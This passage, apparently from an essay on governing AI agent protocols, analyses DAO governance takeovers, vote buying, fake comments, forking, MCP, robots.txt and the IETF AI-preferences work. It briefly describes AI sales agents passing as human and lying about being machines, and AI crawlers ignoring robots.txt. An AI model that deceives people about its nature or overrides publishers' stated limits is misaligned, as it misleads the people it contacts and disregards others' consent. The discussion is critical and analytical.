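A one-block delay before voting starts is enough to stop a flash-loan attack, and several of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied had only that delay. A delay of several days would be safer against a hostile buyer, but a lending service may need to change its settings within hours when prices crash.

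Timelocks also delay urgent repairs. Individual holders can't withdraw money from a common treasury, so a timelock alone does little to protect it. Somebody also needs the power to cancel the decision.

The safeguard is often a guardian, a person or small group who can veto a proposal before it takes effect. The team that built a Security Council for the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) DAO estimated that it had helped prevent a potential loss of about $150 million. The estimate appears in the team's payment request, which is included in the ENS documentation. A guardian can act quickly but can also veto honest proposals, so only decisions the guardian tolerates take effect. After it was attacked, Beanstalk went further and made control harder to buy by taking it away from token holders. It replaced on-chain voting with a wallet that needed several keyholders' approval.

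### The takeovers of 2026

Someone who can afford to hold tokens for a couple of weeks can get past a snapshot, a voting delay and a timelock. Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs, and control of tokens played a part in 14 of them. Only nine involved flaws in code, although nearly all the flaws found in security audits were of that kind.

BonkDAO, which governs a token on the Solana blockchain, estimated that it lost about $20 million on 6 July 2026, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reconstructs the attack. On 30 June someone filed a reform proposal that included an instruction to send 4.4 trillion BONK to a private wallet. Four days later someone used another wallet to begin buying and borrowing BONK,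 until it held about 882 billion. This was roughly 1% of the supply and just enough to exceed the quorum, and it cost about $4.4 million. Other holders cast only 711 million votes against the proposal. The program sent the tokens as soon as the vote closed, because BonkDAO had set its timelock to zero.

The attacker then withdrew the tokens used to vote, so most of the $4.4 million was recoverable. The cost was any interest, fees and fall in the tokens' price. A snapshot on 30 June would have excluded these votes, but the attacker could have avoided this by buying the tokens before filing the proposal.

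Six days was long enough for someone to notice the transfer. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes a similar attempt on hyUSD, a dormant token project. Monitoring software flagged the proposal because it would install unfamiliar code, the core developers alerted the community, and holders gathered enough opposing votes to make the attacker give up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells that software, so it has reason to present the case favourably. The stakes were also small, at about $80,000 of deposits and some staked tokens. Still, the defence depended on people who were watching and had time to act.

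Term Finance, a lending service, had a seven-day timelock and let depositors veto changes, but it still lost about $8.5 million on 23 August, according to estimates by two security firms in The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). Depositors had to convert their shares into voting tokens before they could vote, and almost nobody had. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* found that only one account could vote in the main ether vault, and it held 0.05 converted shares. The attacker deposited half an ether, worth about $951 at the time according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*, and got about 90% of the votes. Depositing $5 in each of five other vaults gave the attacker control of those too.

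The attacker copied the title and wording of Term's routine proposals, and nobody objected for six days. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, shows that the first of the proposal's 17 actions set the timelock to zero, so the remaining actions could empty the vault immediately. A DAO can prevent this fairly easily by applying the existing timelock to any change to the timelock itself.

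Sawinyh (2026), writing within hours of the theft, argues in *Term Finance* that the attacker, who held only 0.017% of the vault's shares, didn't need a majority because Term treated silence as consent. The later reports by Nexus Mutual and Anmol count only converted shares as votes. Their reading fits better with what happened when depositors tried to stop the attacker. Some converted their shares that morning, which pushed the attacker below half of the votes for two vaults and, according to Nexus Mutual, saved them. The largest depositor in the ether vault converted 2,837 shares, but more than an hour too late. If that depositor had converted them a week earlier, they could have outvoted the attacker by more than 5,800 to one.

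The evidence on Hifi Finance, another lending service, is thinner. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on one blockchain researcher, who said in October that an attacker had won control with last-minute votes, created 25 million governance tokens and moved about $1 million of users' collateral. When Feichtinger and colleagues examined Hifi in March 2024, it had a voting delay and a timelock of about two days each, but no guardian. Three accounts each held more tokens than all the delegates combined. If those settings were still in place, they would have stopped a flash-loan attack but given little protection against a large holder. Lido's DAO defends against last-minute votes with a second round in which people can only vote against a proposal or withdraw their support.

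Smaller cases were similar. At Moonwell, about $1,800 worth of votes put roughly $1 million at risk before opponents took the lead, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*. AMBCrypto reports that an attacker bought more than half the Token of Power supply, then proposed, voted and executed in one transaction, taking about $1.58 million from a linked pool. Four years after Beanstalk, the system still allowed a proposal to be executed in the same transaction as the vote.

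Sometimes the only remedy is to override the ledger. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes how someone spent $20,200 on votes and gained control of applications holding $9.5 million. The companies and individuals who run Cosmos Hub, a connected network, shut it all down for about a day and moved some of the tokens out of the attacker's wallet. This limited the loss to $1.8 million, but it also showed that a fairly small group could stop everyone's transactions and take tokens from an account, an intervention that token voting is supposed to make unnecessary.

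### Renting votes in public and in secret

An attacker can borrow tokens instead of buying them. In early 2022 someone took out an ordinary loan of a large amount of MakerDAO's governance token, apparently to sway a vote, and returned it after others noticed. Ordinary loans can last through a snapshot, but the borrower has to put up collateral.

A vote market removes that requirement. Feichtinger and colleagues describe Paladin Lending, where holders deposited tokens in a pool and earned fees. A borrower paid for the votes, and a program delegated them for a limited period. The lender didn't need collateral because the borrower never received the tokens. Paladin's pools were too small for an attack that used only their votes.

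Rentals at Paladin were at least public, so other voters could respond. Researchers have built prototypes of a "Dark DAO", a vote market that hides its deals. For example, a holder could put an account's key in secure hardware that lets a buyer cast the votes but not spend the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no Dark DAO in use, though a successful one would be hard to find.

Secret ballots make vote buying harder in political elections because someone can take a bribe and still vote as they like without the buyer knowing. In most DAOs, the buyer can check the vote on the ledger. Hiding votes until the poll closes would help against last-minute tactics and bandwagons, but it doesn't stop bribery if everyone can see the ballots afterwards. Hiding them permanently would help more, unless sellers hand over their voting keys, but it would also prevent token holders from checking how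 their delegates voted.

Delegates with few tokens of their own may be the cheapest to bribe. Some might face criminal charges as well as a loss of reputation, and that risk probably deters them more than any fall in the token's price would.

### When the prize is a rule

The agent-norms DAO might have no treasury worth stealing. To a company whose sales agents pass as human, though, defeating the disclosure amendment could be worth a great deal. Suppose these agents bring in sales of $200 million a year at a 20% profit margin, and the company expects disclosure to cost it a tenth of them. Blocking the amendment is then worth

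$200 million × 10% × 20% = $4 million a year

The tokens needed to outvote the amendment's supporters would cost about $10 million. Supporters can file the amendment again the following week, so the company would have to keep the tokens or be ready to get them back. If tying up the money costs 8% a year and the tokens lose another 10% of their value, holding them costs

$10 million × (8% + 10%) = $1.8 million

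for the first year. The company still comes out $2.2 million ahead, and renting votes might be cheaper.

QuillAudits recommends setting a quorum that would cost more to buy than the treasury is worth. The agent-norms DAO couldn't apply that test. It would have to estimate what each rule was worth to every company affected, and that value could grow with the market for agents while the token's price stayed the same.

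The other defences also work less well for rules. A guardian could cancel a bought vote to delete the disclosure rule, but couldn't help if the company had bought enough votes to defeat the amendment in the first place. A timelock has the same limitation. Monitoring software can flag a transfer to an unfamiliar wallet, but a vote against an amendment looks the same whether the voter sincerely objects or wants to protect sales. The company might not be breaking the law, and it could describe buying votes as taking part in governance.

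People can restore a conduct rule after a bad vote, but they may never recover money stolen from a treasury. A big company also has more to lose from exposure than an anonymous thief. But a tenant who got a deceptive call before the rule was restored could only hope for a better vote next year.

### Borrowed names at AFRINIC

Where each member has one vote, someone with a narrow interest can collect other members' votes through proxies. AFRINIC, the non-profit that allocates internet addresses in Africa, had spent years in litigation and without a working board when a court-appointed receiver organized an election in June 2025. Its members, which include internet providers and other network operators, could use a power of attorney to authorize someone else to vote for them.

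The receiver halted the voting after a dispute over one of these documents and later annulled the election. Some members alleged that other people had voted in their names without permission. A new election in September filled the board.

AFRINIC's board has influence over IP addresses that companies can lease or sell for a lot of money, so people had a reason to gather votes even though there was no treasury to take. Proxies have a legitimate use for small providers, which may not be able to send someone to a meeting. But the organizers need to check that the member really granted the proxy, ideally by contacting them through details already on file before voting starts. Limiting how many proxies one person can hold would also help. AFRINIC's members at least had a known list of voters and someone with the power to annul the result, which a DAO with anonymous accounts and automatic execution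 can't easily offer.

### Supporters who don't exist

A public consultation usually has no list of voters, so inventing supporters is easier than borrowing real people's names. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments, many using real people's names without consent. One college student used software and invented names to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules.

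Those comments were often repetitive, which helped investigators, but language models can make each one different. In a 2019 experiment, the Harvard student Max Weiss submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people asked to tell similar comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. In another experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed about 7,000 US state legislators and got replies to 15.4% of the messages written by GPT-3, an early language model, and 17.3% of those written by people. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's.

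Sending many supportive messages should achieve little at the IETF, but the duty to address objections creates a different weakness. A company could use agents to produce 500 plausible, slightly different objections to the disclosure amendment. Checking whether an objection is new takes much longer than generating one. The chair could use a model to group similar objections, then ask for evidence for each distinct one, such as a working test with a chain of three agents. That would burden some honest participants, such as a women's refuge, which shouldn't have to build software to have its objection heard.

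Invented people can also gain trust over time. In 2021 an account called Jia Tan began sending useful changes to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Other accounts, with little history of their own, complained that the project was moving slowly and pressed its volunteer maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a back door. An engineer discovered it by chance after noticing that logins were slightly slow. As far as anyone knows, people ran these accounts by hand. AI agents could now run dozens of them at once, and a protocol project that promotes its most helpful contributors may have trouble telling them apart from real volunteers.

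An attacker might also use invented volunteers to pack the IETF's nominating committee, which is chosen by lottery. Duke calculates that packing the committee could take hundreds of volunteers, but each needs only a few logins to qualify. The attacker could invent their employers too, which would defeat the limit on seats per employer. Others can object to names on the published list, and a short video call with each person selected would catch the crudest fakes.

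Stricter identity checks bring back the privacy problems of Proof of Humanity and World ID. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let someone prove to a website that they were a real person without revealing who they were. An issuer would give each person only one credential, and cryptography would prevent websites from linking their activity across services. The woman in hiding could then comment without giving the project her name, but she would still have to trust the issuer, and she could sell or lend her credential.

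Checks on senders' identities make sense only for decisions that depend on the number of supporters. A chair can judge a warning about a violent former partner on its merits, even if a machine wrote it, but 100,000 messages shouldn't count as evidence of public opinion until someone has contacted a random sample of the senders. An assembly drawn by lot avoids most of this problem, because the organizer chooses whom to invite by post, and invented tenants don't have postal addresses. The organizer would still need to confirm that whoever turns up is the person invited, especially if the assembly meets online.

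## What happens when dissenters fork the rules

If a company bought enough votes in the agent-norms DAO to defeat the disclosure amendment, the tenants' association could reject the result and fork the rules by copying the text, adding the amendment and inviting others to join. The company could also fork the rules if it lost. Defenders of open protocols often treat this freedom as a safeguard, because rule-makers who abuse their position may lose their followers.

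### Leaving when others stay

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the argument its usual terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied people can leave an organization (exit) or complain, protest and vote (voice). A believable threat to leave often makes leaders listen, but exit can weaken voice. Hirschman described a "lazy monopolist" that is glad to see its fussiest customers go elsewhere, since they would have complained the most. The W3C lost one of its most persistent critics when the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned over copy protection.

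In *Exit, voice, and forking*, Berg and Berg (2020) treat forking as another option, in which dissenters leave as a group and take a copy of the institution with them, so they don't have to start from nothing. In *Blockchain*, Arruñada and Garicano argue that forking protects people who have invested in a network from being exploited by the others, but makes changes harder to coordinate because nobody can commit the whole network to a change.

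Most software forks have little to do with protest. Berg and Berg cite a study of 566 forked programs in which only four of 381 identifiable motives involved disagreements or breaches of trust. About half of the forks added content or narrowed a program's focus. But in a study of 26 larger and more mature projects, 46% of forks arose from governance problems or cultural differences. Agent protocols are more like these larger projects.

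The usual reply is that the right to leave is useless if everyone else stays. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, point out that a user can copy an entire open-source program with one command, but may struggle to persuade anyone else to use the copy. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) reports that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, registrations on Mastodon, a network that no single company runs, rose along with discussion of the purchase. But the migration remained incomplete because people couldn't take their Twitter connections with them and Mastodon worked differently.

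### Ethereum and Ethereum Classic

In June 2016 an attacker took about $50 million worth of ether from The DAO, an investment fund that was one of the first DAOs. The fund let members exit by splitting off into a "child" DAO and later withdrawing their share. The attacker used a flaw in this feature to withdraw money repeatedly. The ether then had to stay in a child DAO for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to consider changing the ledger.

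Kiffer, Levin and Mislove explain in *Stick a fork in it* that blockchains use forks even for ordinary changes. People who install the new software follow the new rules, and anyone who refuses stays on the old ones, so a disputed change can split the network permanently. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether Ethereum should fork. Fortune (2016) reported that Ethereum's developers lobbied for the fork. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% of the votes supported it, but the votes cast represented only about 5.5% of all ether.

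On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's members could recover their money. Friendly hackers had earlier taken out some of this ether to protect it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added transactions to the ledger, had adopted the change.

The dissenters only had to keep running the old software. They named their chain Ethereum Classic, and its declaration of independence promised a ledger "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The attacker still owned the stolen coins on that ledger. Everyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both chains, and the exchange Poloniex soon let people trade the old chain's coin. The larger side kept the name Ethereum. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, wrote that the foundation would put its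 resources into the changed chain, though it had never opposed spinoffs.

Ethereum Classic has survived, but being small made it less safe. *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) put its computing power at around 16% of Ethereum's and warned that Ethereum's miners could easily attack it. Someone with more than half of a chain's computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice. An attacker did this to several exchanges in January 2019, costing them an estimated $1.1 million, according to *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019). Ethereum Classic's computing power had dropped as its coin lost value.

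At first, the shared history also let people copy a payment made on one chain and repeat it on the other. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) credits research on this weakness with making chain identifiers, which mark the chain each transaction belongs to, standard in later forks. Agents would need something similar if their conduct rules split, since a user who approves a purchase under one set of rules hasn't necessarily approved it under another.

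### Steem and Hive

Steem was a blockchain for blogging, on which token holders elected 20 main operators to run the network. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steemit owned roughly a fifth of all the tokens and had said it wouldn't vote with them. The elected operators didn't trust Sun to keep to this, so they froze the company's tokens.

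In early March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, helped Sun replace all 20 operators by voting with their customers' tokens. To vote, the exchanges had to lock up the tokens, and fully unlocking them took 13 weeks. Binance's chief executive said the exchange had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes, but the two sides couldn't agree on who should run the network.

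On 20 March the dissenters launched Hive. They copied Steem's accounts, posts and balances but left out Steemit's tokens and those of some accounts that had supported Sun's operators. Most other holders had tokens on both chains and could use either. Sun's side kept the Steem name, the main website and Steemit's tokens. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists Hive with Ethereum Classic as a use of forking, but besides keeping the old rules, the Hive dissenters removed the holding that had made the takeover possible.

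Dissenters who left Steem for Hive could still lose what they owned on Steem. In May 2020, Steem's new operators changed the software again and seized about 23.6 million tokens, worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to supporters of Hive. A credible exit therefore requires some protection for people who have left but still have property or customers in the system they left.

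### Nouns DAO's built-in exit

Nouns DAO auctioned one token a day and put the proceeds in a common treasury. Each token came with a cartoon picture and one vote. In 2023 some members thought the DAO was wasting money. The treasury also held more ether per token than a token's market price, so traders could profit by buying tokens and leaving with a share of the treasury.

The DAO had adopted an exit procedure that year. If the holders of 20% of the tokens committed to leaving, a program would create a new DAO and give it their share of the treasury. Any other token holder could join them during a seven-day window. In September the holders of 472 tokens, more than half the total, left with about 16,700 ether, worth around $27 million. The original DAO kept its name, its daily auctions and the rest of the treasury. The new one let members cash out, and many did.

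This is a good way to protect a minority's money, because a majority can't easily take the whole treasury if the minority can leave with its share first. Feichtinger and colleagues note that the process is usually too slow to stop an attack that nobody foresaw, and that it may not work at all where a DAO controls something it can't divide, such as the settings of a lending service. A conduct rule can't be divided either, so people who want agents to disclose whom they act for can't take a share of the rule with them when they leave.

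### The two versions of HTML

HTML, the web's basic language, split because the W3C, its official standards body, and the browser makers disagreed about how to develop it. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML so that websites could work more like ordinary programs. Most of those voting rejected the idea. The W3C was developing a stricter successor, XHTML 2, which wasn't fully compatible with existing pages. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to develop HTML themselves.

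Browser makers could follow the new group by changing their own software. Website authors mostly had to use whatever the browsers supported. The W3C kept its official standing and procedures, but these didn't help much when the people who would have to build XHTML 2 had lost interest. In 2007 the W3C adopted the WHATWG's text as the starting point for its own work, and later gave up on XHTML 2.

The two groups then disagreed about how to publish HTML. The WHATWG wanted a text that its editors could revise continuously, while the W3C wanted numbered versions that stayed fixed. From about 2012 they maintained separate texts, which differed in places even though the groups copied from each other. Under an agreement in May 2019, the W3C stopped publishing its own version and now helps review the WHATWG's, which it can endorse at intervals.

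The dissenters had been right about what websites needed, and their exit corrected a mistake that the W3C's procedures had not. It didn't spread control more widely, though. The WHATWG accepts proposals from anyone, but its steering group consists of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, whose browsers gave them the power to leave.

### When a minority can hold out

A simple model helps explain why some forks last. Suppose N companies operate agents, and m of them follow a minority rule. An operator gains b from each partner that follows the same rule and v from keeping the rule it prefers. For now, assume the two camps don't deal with each other.

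An operator in the minority has m − 1 partners, so its position is worth v + b(m − 1). If it switched sides alone, it would gain N − m partners and lose its preferred rule. It stays if

v + b(m − 1) > b(N − m)

or roughly if v > b(N − 2m). With 100 operators and b = 1, the preferred rule must be worth more than 80 if ten operators follow it, but only 20 if 40 do. If ten operators valued their rule at 70, one of them would give up, leaving the others with fewer partners and even more reason to follow.

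Starting a fork is harder than keeping one going. Before the split, each of the 100 operators has 99 partners. If 40 leave together, each keeps only 39, so leaving is worthwhile only if the preferred rule is worth more to each of them than the 60 partners they lose. The general condition is v > b(N − m), where v is the value of the preferred rule to an operator, b is the benefit of each partner, N is the total number of operators, and m is the number who leave.

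A fork can therefore continue after it has stopped being useful. Suppose the 40 operators come to value their rule at only 30. Staying is worth 69 to each of them and switching alone is worth 60, so nobody switches. Each would have 99 if they all returned together, but that would take an agreement like the one that ended the HTML split.

Translation between the camps makes it cheaper to leave. If it preserves a share t of the value of partners on the other side, the conditions become roughly v > (1 − t)b(N − 2m) for staying and v > (1 − t)b(N − m) for leaving together. With t at three-quarters, the thresholds are:

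| Operators in the minority | To stay, no translation | To leave together, no translation | To stay, with translation | To leave together, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |

The model unrealistically treats every partner as equally valuable. A small toolmaker may get most of its business through ChatGPT and Claude, and would follow them even if 90 other operators joined the other camp. In practice, a camp's ability to attract partners depends on how much business it represents, and a few large companies can represent enough.

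### Why translation doesn't work for conduct

Agents can often use two message formats. Each MCP request includes its protocol version, so a server can support an old version and a new one side by side. Where two protocols differ more, a program between the agents can convert requests from one format to the other, so that a removal firm's agent can still process a tenant's request for a van on Friday.

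A program that converts between two camps' conduct rules can't resolve a contradiction between them. Suppose one camp requires an agent to name its client when asked, and another forbids this without the client's permission. A landowner's agent from the first camp asks a buyer's agent from the second who its client is, and the buyer hasn't given permission. Whether the buyer's agent answers or refuses, it breaks one camp's rule. A program between them would have the same problem, because it would have to either supply the name or withhold it.

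The buyer's agent could follow different rules with different partners, but that doesn't help when the partner comes from the other camp. The two agents would have to agree on which rule applied before they started, or not deal with each other. Ethereum could give each side its own ledger, with the stolen ether returned on one and not on the other, but a single deal can't follow both rules, because the landowner's agent either learns the name or doesn't.

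Some differences are easier to reconcile. If one camp requires disclosure and the other merely allows silence, an agent can satisfy both by always disclosing. The stricter rule might then spread, because a company may find it simpler to build one agent that both camps will accept.

### The disclosure amendment after a split

Suppose the amendment passes and ten of 100 operators leave, including the company with the human-sounding sales agents. Avoiding disclosure is worth $4 million a year to that company, on the figures used earlier. By the model, it would stay outside if each partner was worth less than

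$4 million / 80 = $50,000 a year

That assumes the other 90 operators refuse to work with agents that don't disclose that they are machines, and they might not. A removal firm's payment provider has little reason to care whether the firm's agent told a tenant it was a machine. If the provider doesn't ask, the company keeps its partners and its profits. The tenant can't refuse to deal with a machine either if she thinks it is a person.

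If the amendment failed, its supporters could adopt it among themselves, but they wouldn't need a fork to do that, since any company can have its own agent say that it is an AI. A fork would be useful mainly if its members also refused to deal with agents that don't disclose this, or if the public came to recognize its label. In either case, the sales company could still phone the tenant.

The women's refuge might value confidentiality enough to accept any loss of business, so the model predicts that its fork would last. But a woman in hiding may need to rent a flat and book a van within days. If most landlords' and removal firms' agents won't deal with an agent that withholds its user's name, the fork leaves her without either. An exemption in the main rule would serve her better, but to get one the refuge needs a say in the original process.

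### Whether anyone could fork MCP

MCP's licence lets anyone copy and change the specification and the official software kits, though the Linux Foundation would presumably keep the name. Bucknall and colleagues nevertheless think a rival is "likely infeasible in practice". They cite more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release, and note that many companies that might fund an alternative already support MCP through the Agentic AI Foundation.

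They are probably right about a rival that changed the message formats. Its backers would have to persuade server and application makers to support it, or build a good translation layer and keep it working as MCP changed. A compatible fork would be much easier. A company could keep every format and delete only the principle that users must consent to all access to data. Existing servers would still work, since the protocol doesn't enforce consent. The company could also remove any disclosure feature from its copy of the software kits.

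MCP's conduct rules are much easier to fork than its formats, though a safeguard needs roughly the opposite. The network's size makes it hard for critics to take its users with them if they leave, but it does little to stop a company from dropping one of its duties while staying on the network. Supporters of stricter rules can make a compatible copy just as easily, but they can't impose it on anyone who prefers the original.

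The HTML split shows that dissenters can defeat an established body, but it is weak evidence against Bucknall and colleagues because those dissenters made browsers. The nearest equivalents for MCP are the companies with the most popular AI applications, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already hold platinum seats at the foundation. If two or three of them left together, many toolmakers would have to follow, so their threat to leave would be credible and would add to the influence they already have.

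A group of large companies outside the foundation's leadership could perhaps sustain a fork too. Huawei and Tencent both use A2A and have enough customers in China to support their own version. The tenants' association could not sustain one. Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, which tries to persuade whoever is in charge, from effective voice, which has a binding result. The association has only affective voice, because it can comment on a proposal to MCP but has no binding vote and no network to move to a fork.

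### People with nothing to fork

Even a free exit would be open only to people who are already participants. Ethereum's dissenters had copies of the ledger, and Nouns DAO's had tokens that entitled them to a share of the treasury. Bucknall and colleagues object that the argument from forking assumes only contributors have a valid interest in how MCP is run. The tenant runs no server and holds no token. She could copy MCP's text, but that wouldn't affect the removal firm's agent.

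Agreement among those who leave doesn't mean that outsiders have consented either. Berg and Berg treat British settlement in Australia as an institutional fork, in which colonists brought British law with them and later adapted it. They acknowledge that Indigenous Australians had no say in their dispossession. Far less is at stake in a phone call, but operators who split off to write their own disclosure rule likewise agree only for themselves.

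The tenant does have one form of exit. She can have her own assistant screen her calls and reject any caller that won't say whether it is a machine. That would keep out agents that refuse to answer, but not ones that lie. It might also block useful calls, such as one from the removal firm to say its van will be late.

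## Whether an amended rule changes what agents do

An agent that lies to the tenant's call-screening assistant may well run on software whose specification forbids the lie. Passing the disclosure amendment changes the text of the rules, but several groups of people have to act before it affects what agents say on phone calls.

### From the text to the phone call

1. **Specification.** The rule-makers publish the amended text. Since July 2026, MCP's maintainers have had a formal way to add capabilities as optional extensions with their own version numbers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026). If disclosure became an extension, a developer could support all of the core protocol and leave it out.
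2. **Software libraries.** The people who maintain the software kits turn the rule into code, such as a standard question and a field for the client's name. Other developers can keep using an old version or delete the feature.
3. **Model.** The company that trains the model can teach it to answer the question honestly. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model can train that habit out again.
4. **Operator settings.** The company that deploys the agent, here the removal firm, writes its standing instructions and chooses its name, voice and tools.
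5. **Action.** The tenant asks whether she is talking to a real person, and the model answers. Nobody fully controls this step, because a model sometimes departs from its training and instructions.

Suppose the rule survives each of the four steps after publication nine times in ten, and failures at different steps are unrelated. It then reaches the tenant 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. This estimate is too low in one respect, because a later step can make up for a failure at an earlier one. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, even if the operator has given it a human persona. An agent built on Claude might therefore follow the first half of the amendment even if MCP's maintainers rejected it. Anthropic worded the rule for users, though, so it is less clear how far it protects someone the agent phones. The second half of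 the amendment depends much more on the operator, because a model can't name a client it hasn't been told about.

A token vote directly controls only the first step. A DAO's program can pay out money held on the blockchain, but the removal firm's model and instructions are on private servers, which the program can't read or alter. Secure hardware could prove which software a server was running, but only if the firm agreed to use it, and the firm could still make its sales calls from another machine.

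### Robots.txt

The longest-running conduct rule for automated visitors is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the IETF made it a standard only in 2022. The file doesn't block crawlers, but the big search engines mostly obeyed it because they needed websites to keep letting them in, and the websites wanted the visitors they sent. An AI company that trains on a page or summarizes it may send few visitors back, so both sides have less reason to cooperate.

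For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt file on their university's websites several times and watched 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, estimated that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers are alarmed, so its figure deserves some caution. But both sources may understate how often bots ignore the file, since a bot that poses as a person's browser is hard to count.

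The dispute is partly about what counts as a crawler. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites closed to all bots, asked Perplexity's AI search service about them, and received detailed answers. Perplexity replied that its assistant isn't crawling when it fetches pages to answer a user's question. Google likewise lets most of its user-triggered tools ignore robots.txt. This is reasonable for a single request, because the user could have opened the page herself. But nearly every agent acts for some user, so the exception could cover most of what agents do.

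### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a message browsers sent to ask websites not to track the user. A W3C working group started to standardize it in 2011 but never settled what it required. Advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing history to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting the data for purposes such as measurement and research. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop.

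In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, promised at a White House event to honour the Do Not Track signal within nine months. At the end of May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. The advertisers objected that a default did not express anyone's choice, and the W3C's draft standard also required the signal to reflect the user's own preference. The alliance told companies they could ignore Microsoft's signal, and Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft, changed the widely used Apache web server to discard it. The alliance left the W3C's working group in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring Do Not Track in 2014. Google and Facebook had never changed their practices in response to it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

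Do Not Track was already in trouble before Microsoft turned it on by default, though people often blame Microsoft for its failure. Advertisers and privacy advocates had not agreed on what the signal meant, and the companies that had to comply made their money from tracking, so they could afford to honor it only while few people used it. Microsoft's default did give advertisers an excuse not to comply.

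Global Privacy Control, a very similar signal that privacy advocates and several browser makers launched in 2020, has done better. California requires businesses to treat it as an instruction not to sell the user's personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. The technology had hardly changed, but a law now defined what the signal meant, and the state could fine companies for ignoring it.

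### AI preferences at the IETF

Robots.txt covers which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what its operator may do with them afterwards. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarizes a September 2024 workshop on this subject. The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 and gave it until August 2025 to finish (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*).

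Agreement on the draft looked close. Open Future, the organization of one of the draft's two editors, reports in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that participants in a July design meeting largely supported the overall approach. They remained split over a category for content that an AI system uses while running, rather than learns from in training. The chairs called for final comments in September, and several people then attacked the basis of the draft.

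The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the objection that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so a publisher who refuses "AI" is doing something like refusing the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout, so such a refusal might also remove the publisher from search results. In their IETF slides for the November meeting, the chairs noted that many people had joined since the early agreement, and that nobody had realized how strong the disagreements were. Open participation lets newcomers improve a text, but it also lets them reopen it just before it is finished.

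The group moved its deadline to August 2026 and tried to describe purposes instead. By March it had removed many of the contentious terms. Minutes from the IETF (2026) record a complaint that the group made progress at meetings but little between them. In August, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) offered only two categories, training and search. In September, Keller and Thomson restored a third, "AI use", which covers giving a generative model content that the user has not directly provided.

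How the draft applies to agents depends almost entirely on the word "directly". If the tenant pastes a removal firm's terms into her assistant, she has provided them directly. The group has not decided whether giving the assistant a link also counts. Participants were arguing over such cases on the IETF mailing list at the end of August. In early November the chair was still asking for proposals on open issues and polling people about a meeting in February 2027. The companion draft, which would let publishers put these preferences in robots.txt, had expired by July, according to the IETF.

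The group has agreed most easily on the narrowest points. Each rewrite since October 2025 has kept training and search, though their definitions keep changing. The group also avoided a dispute over compliance by leaving it out. Under Keller and Thomson's text, anyone who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. A finished standard would therefore make it harder for an AI company to claim that it had misunderstood a publisher's preference, but the company would still be free to ignore that preference.

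### Proving which agent is calling

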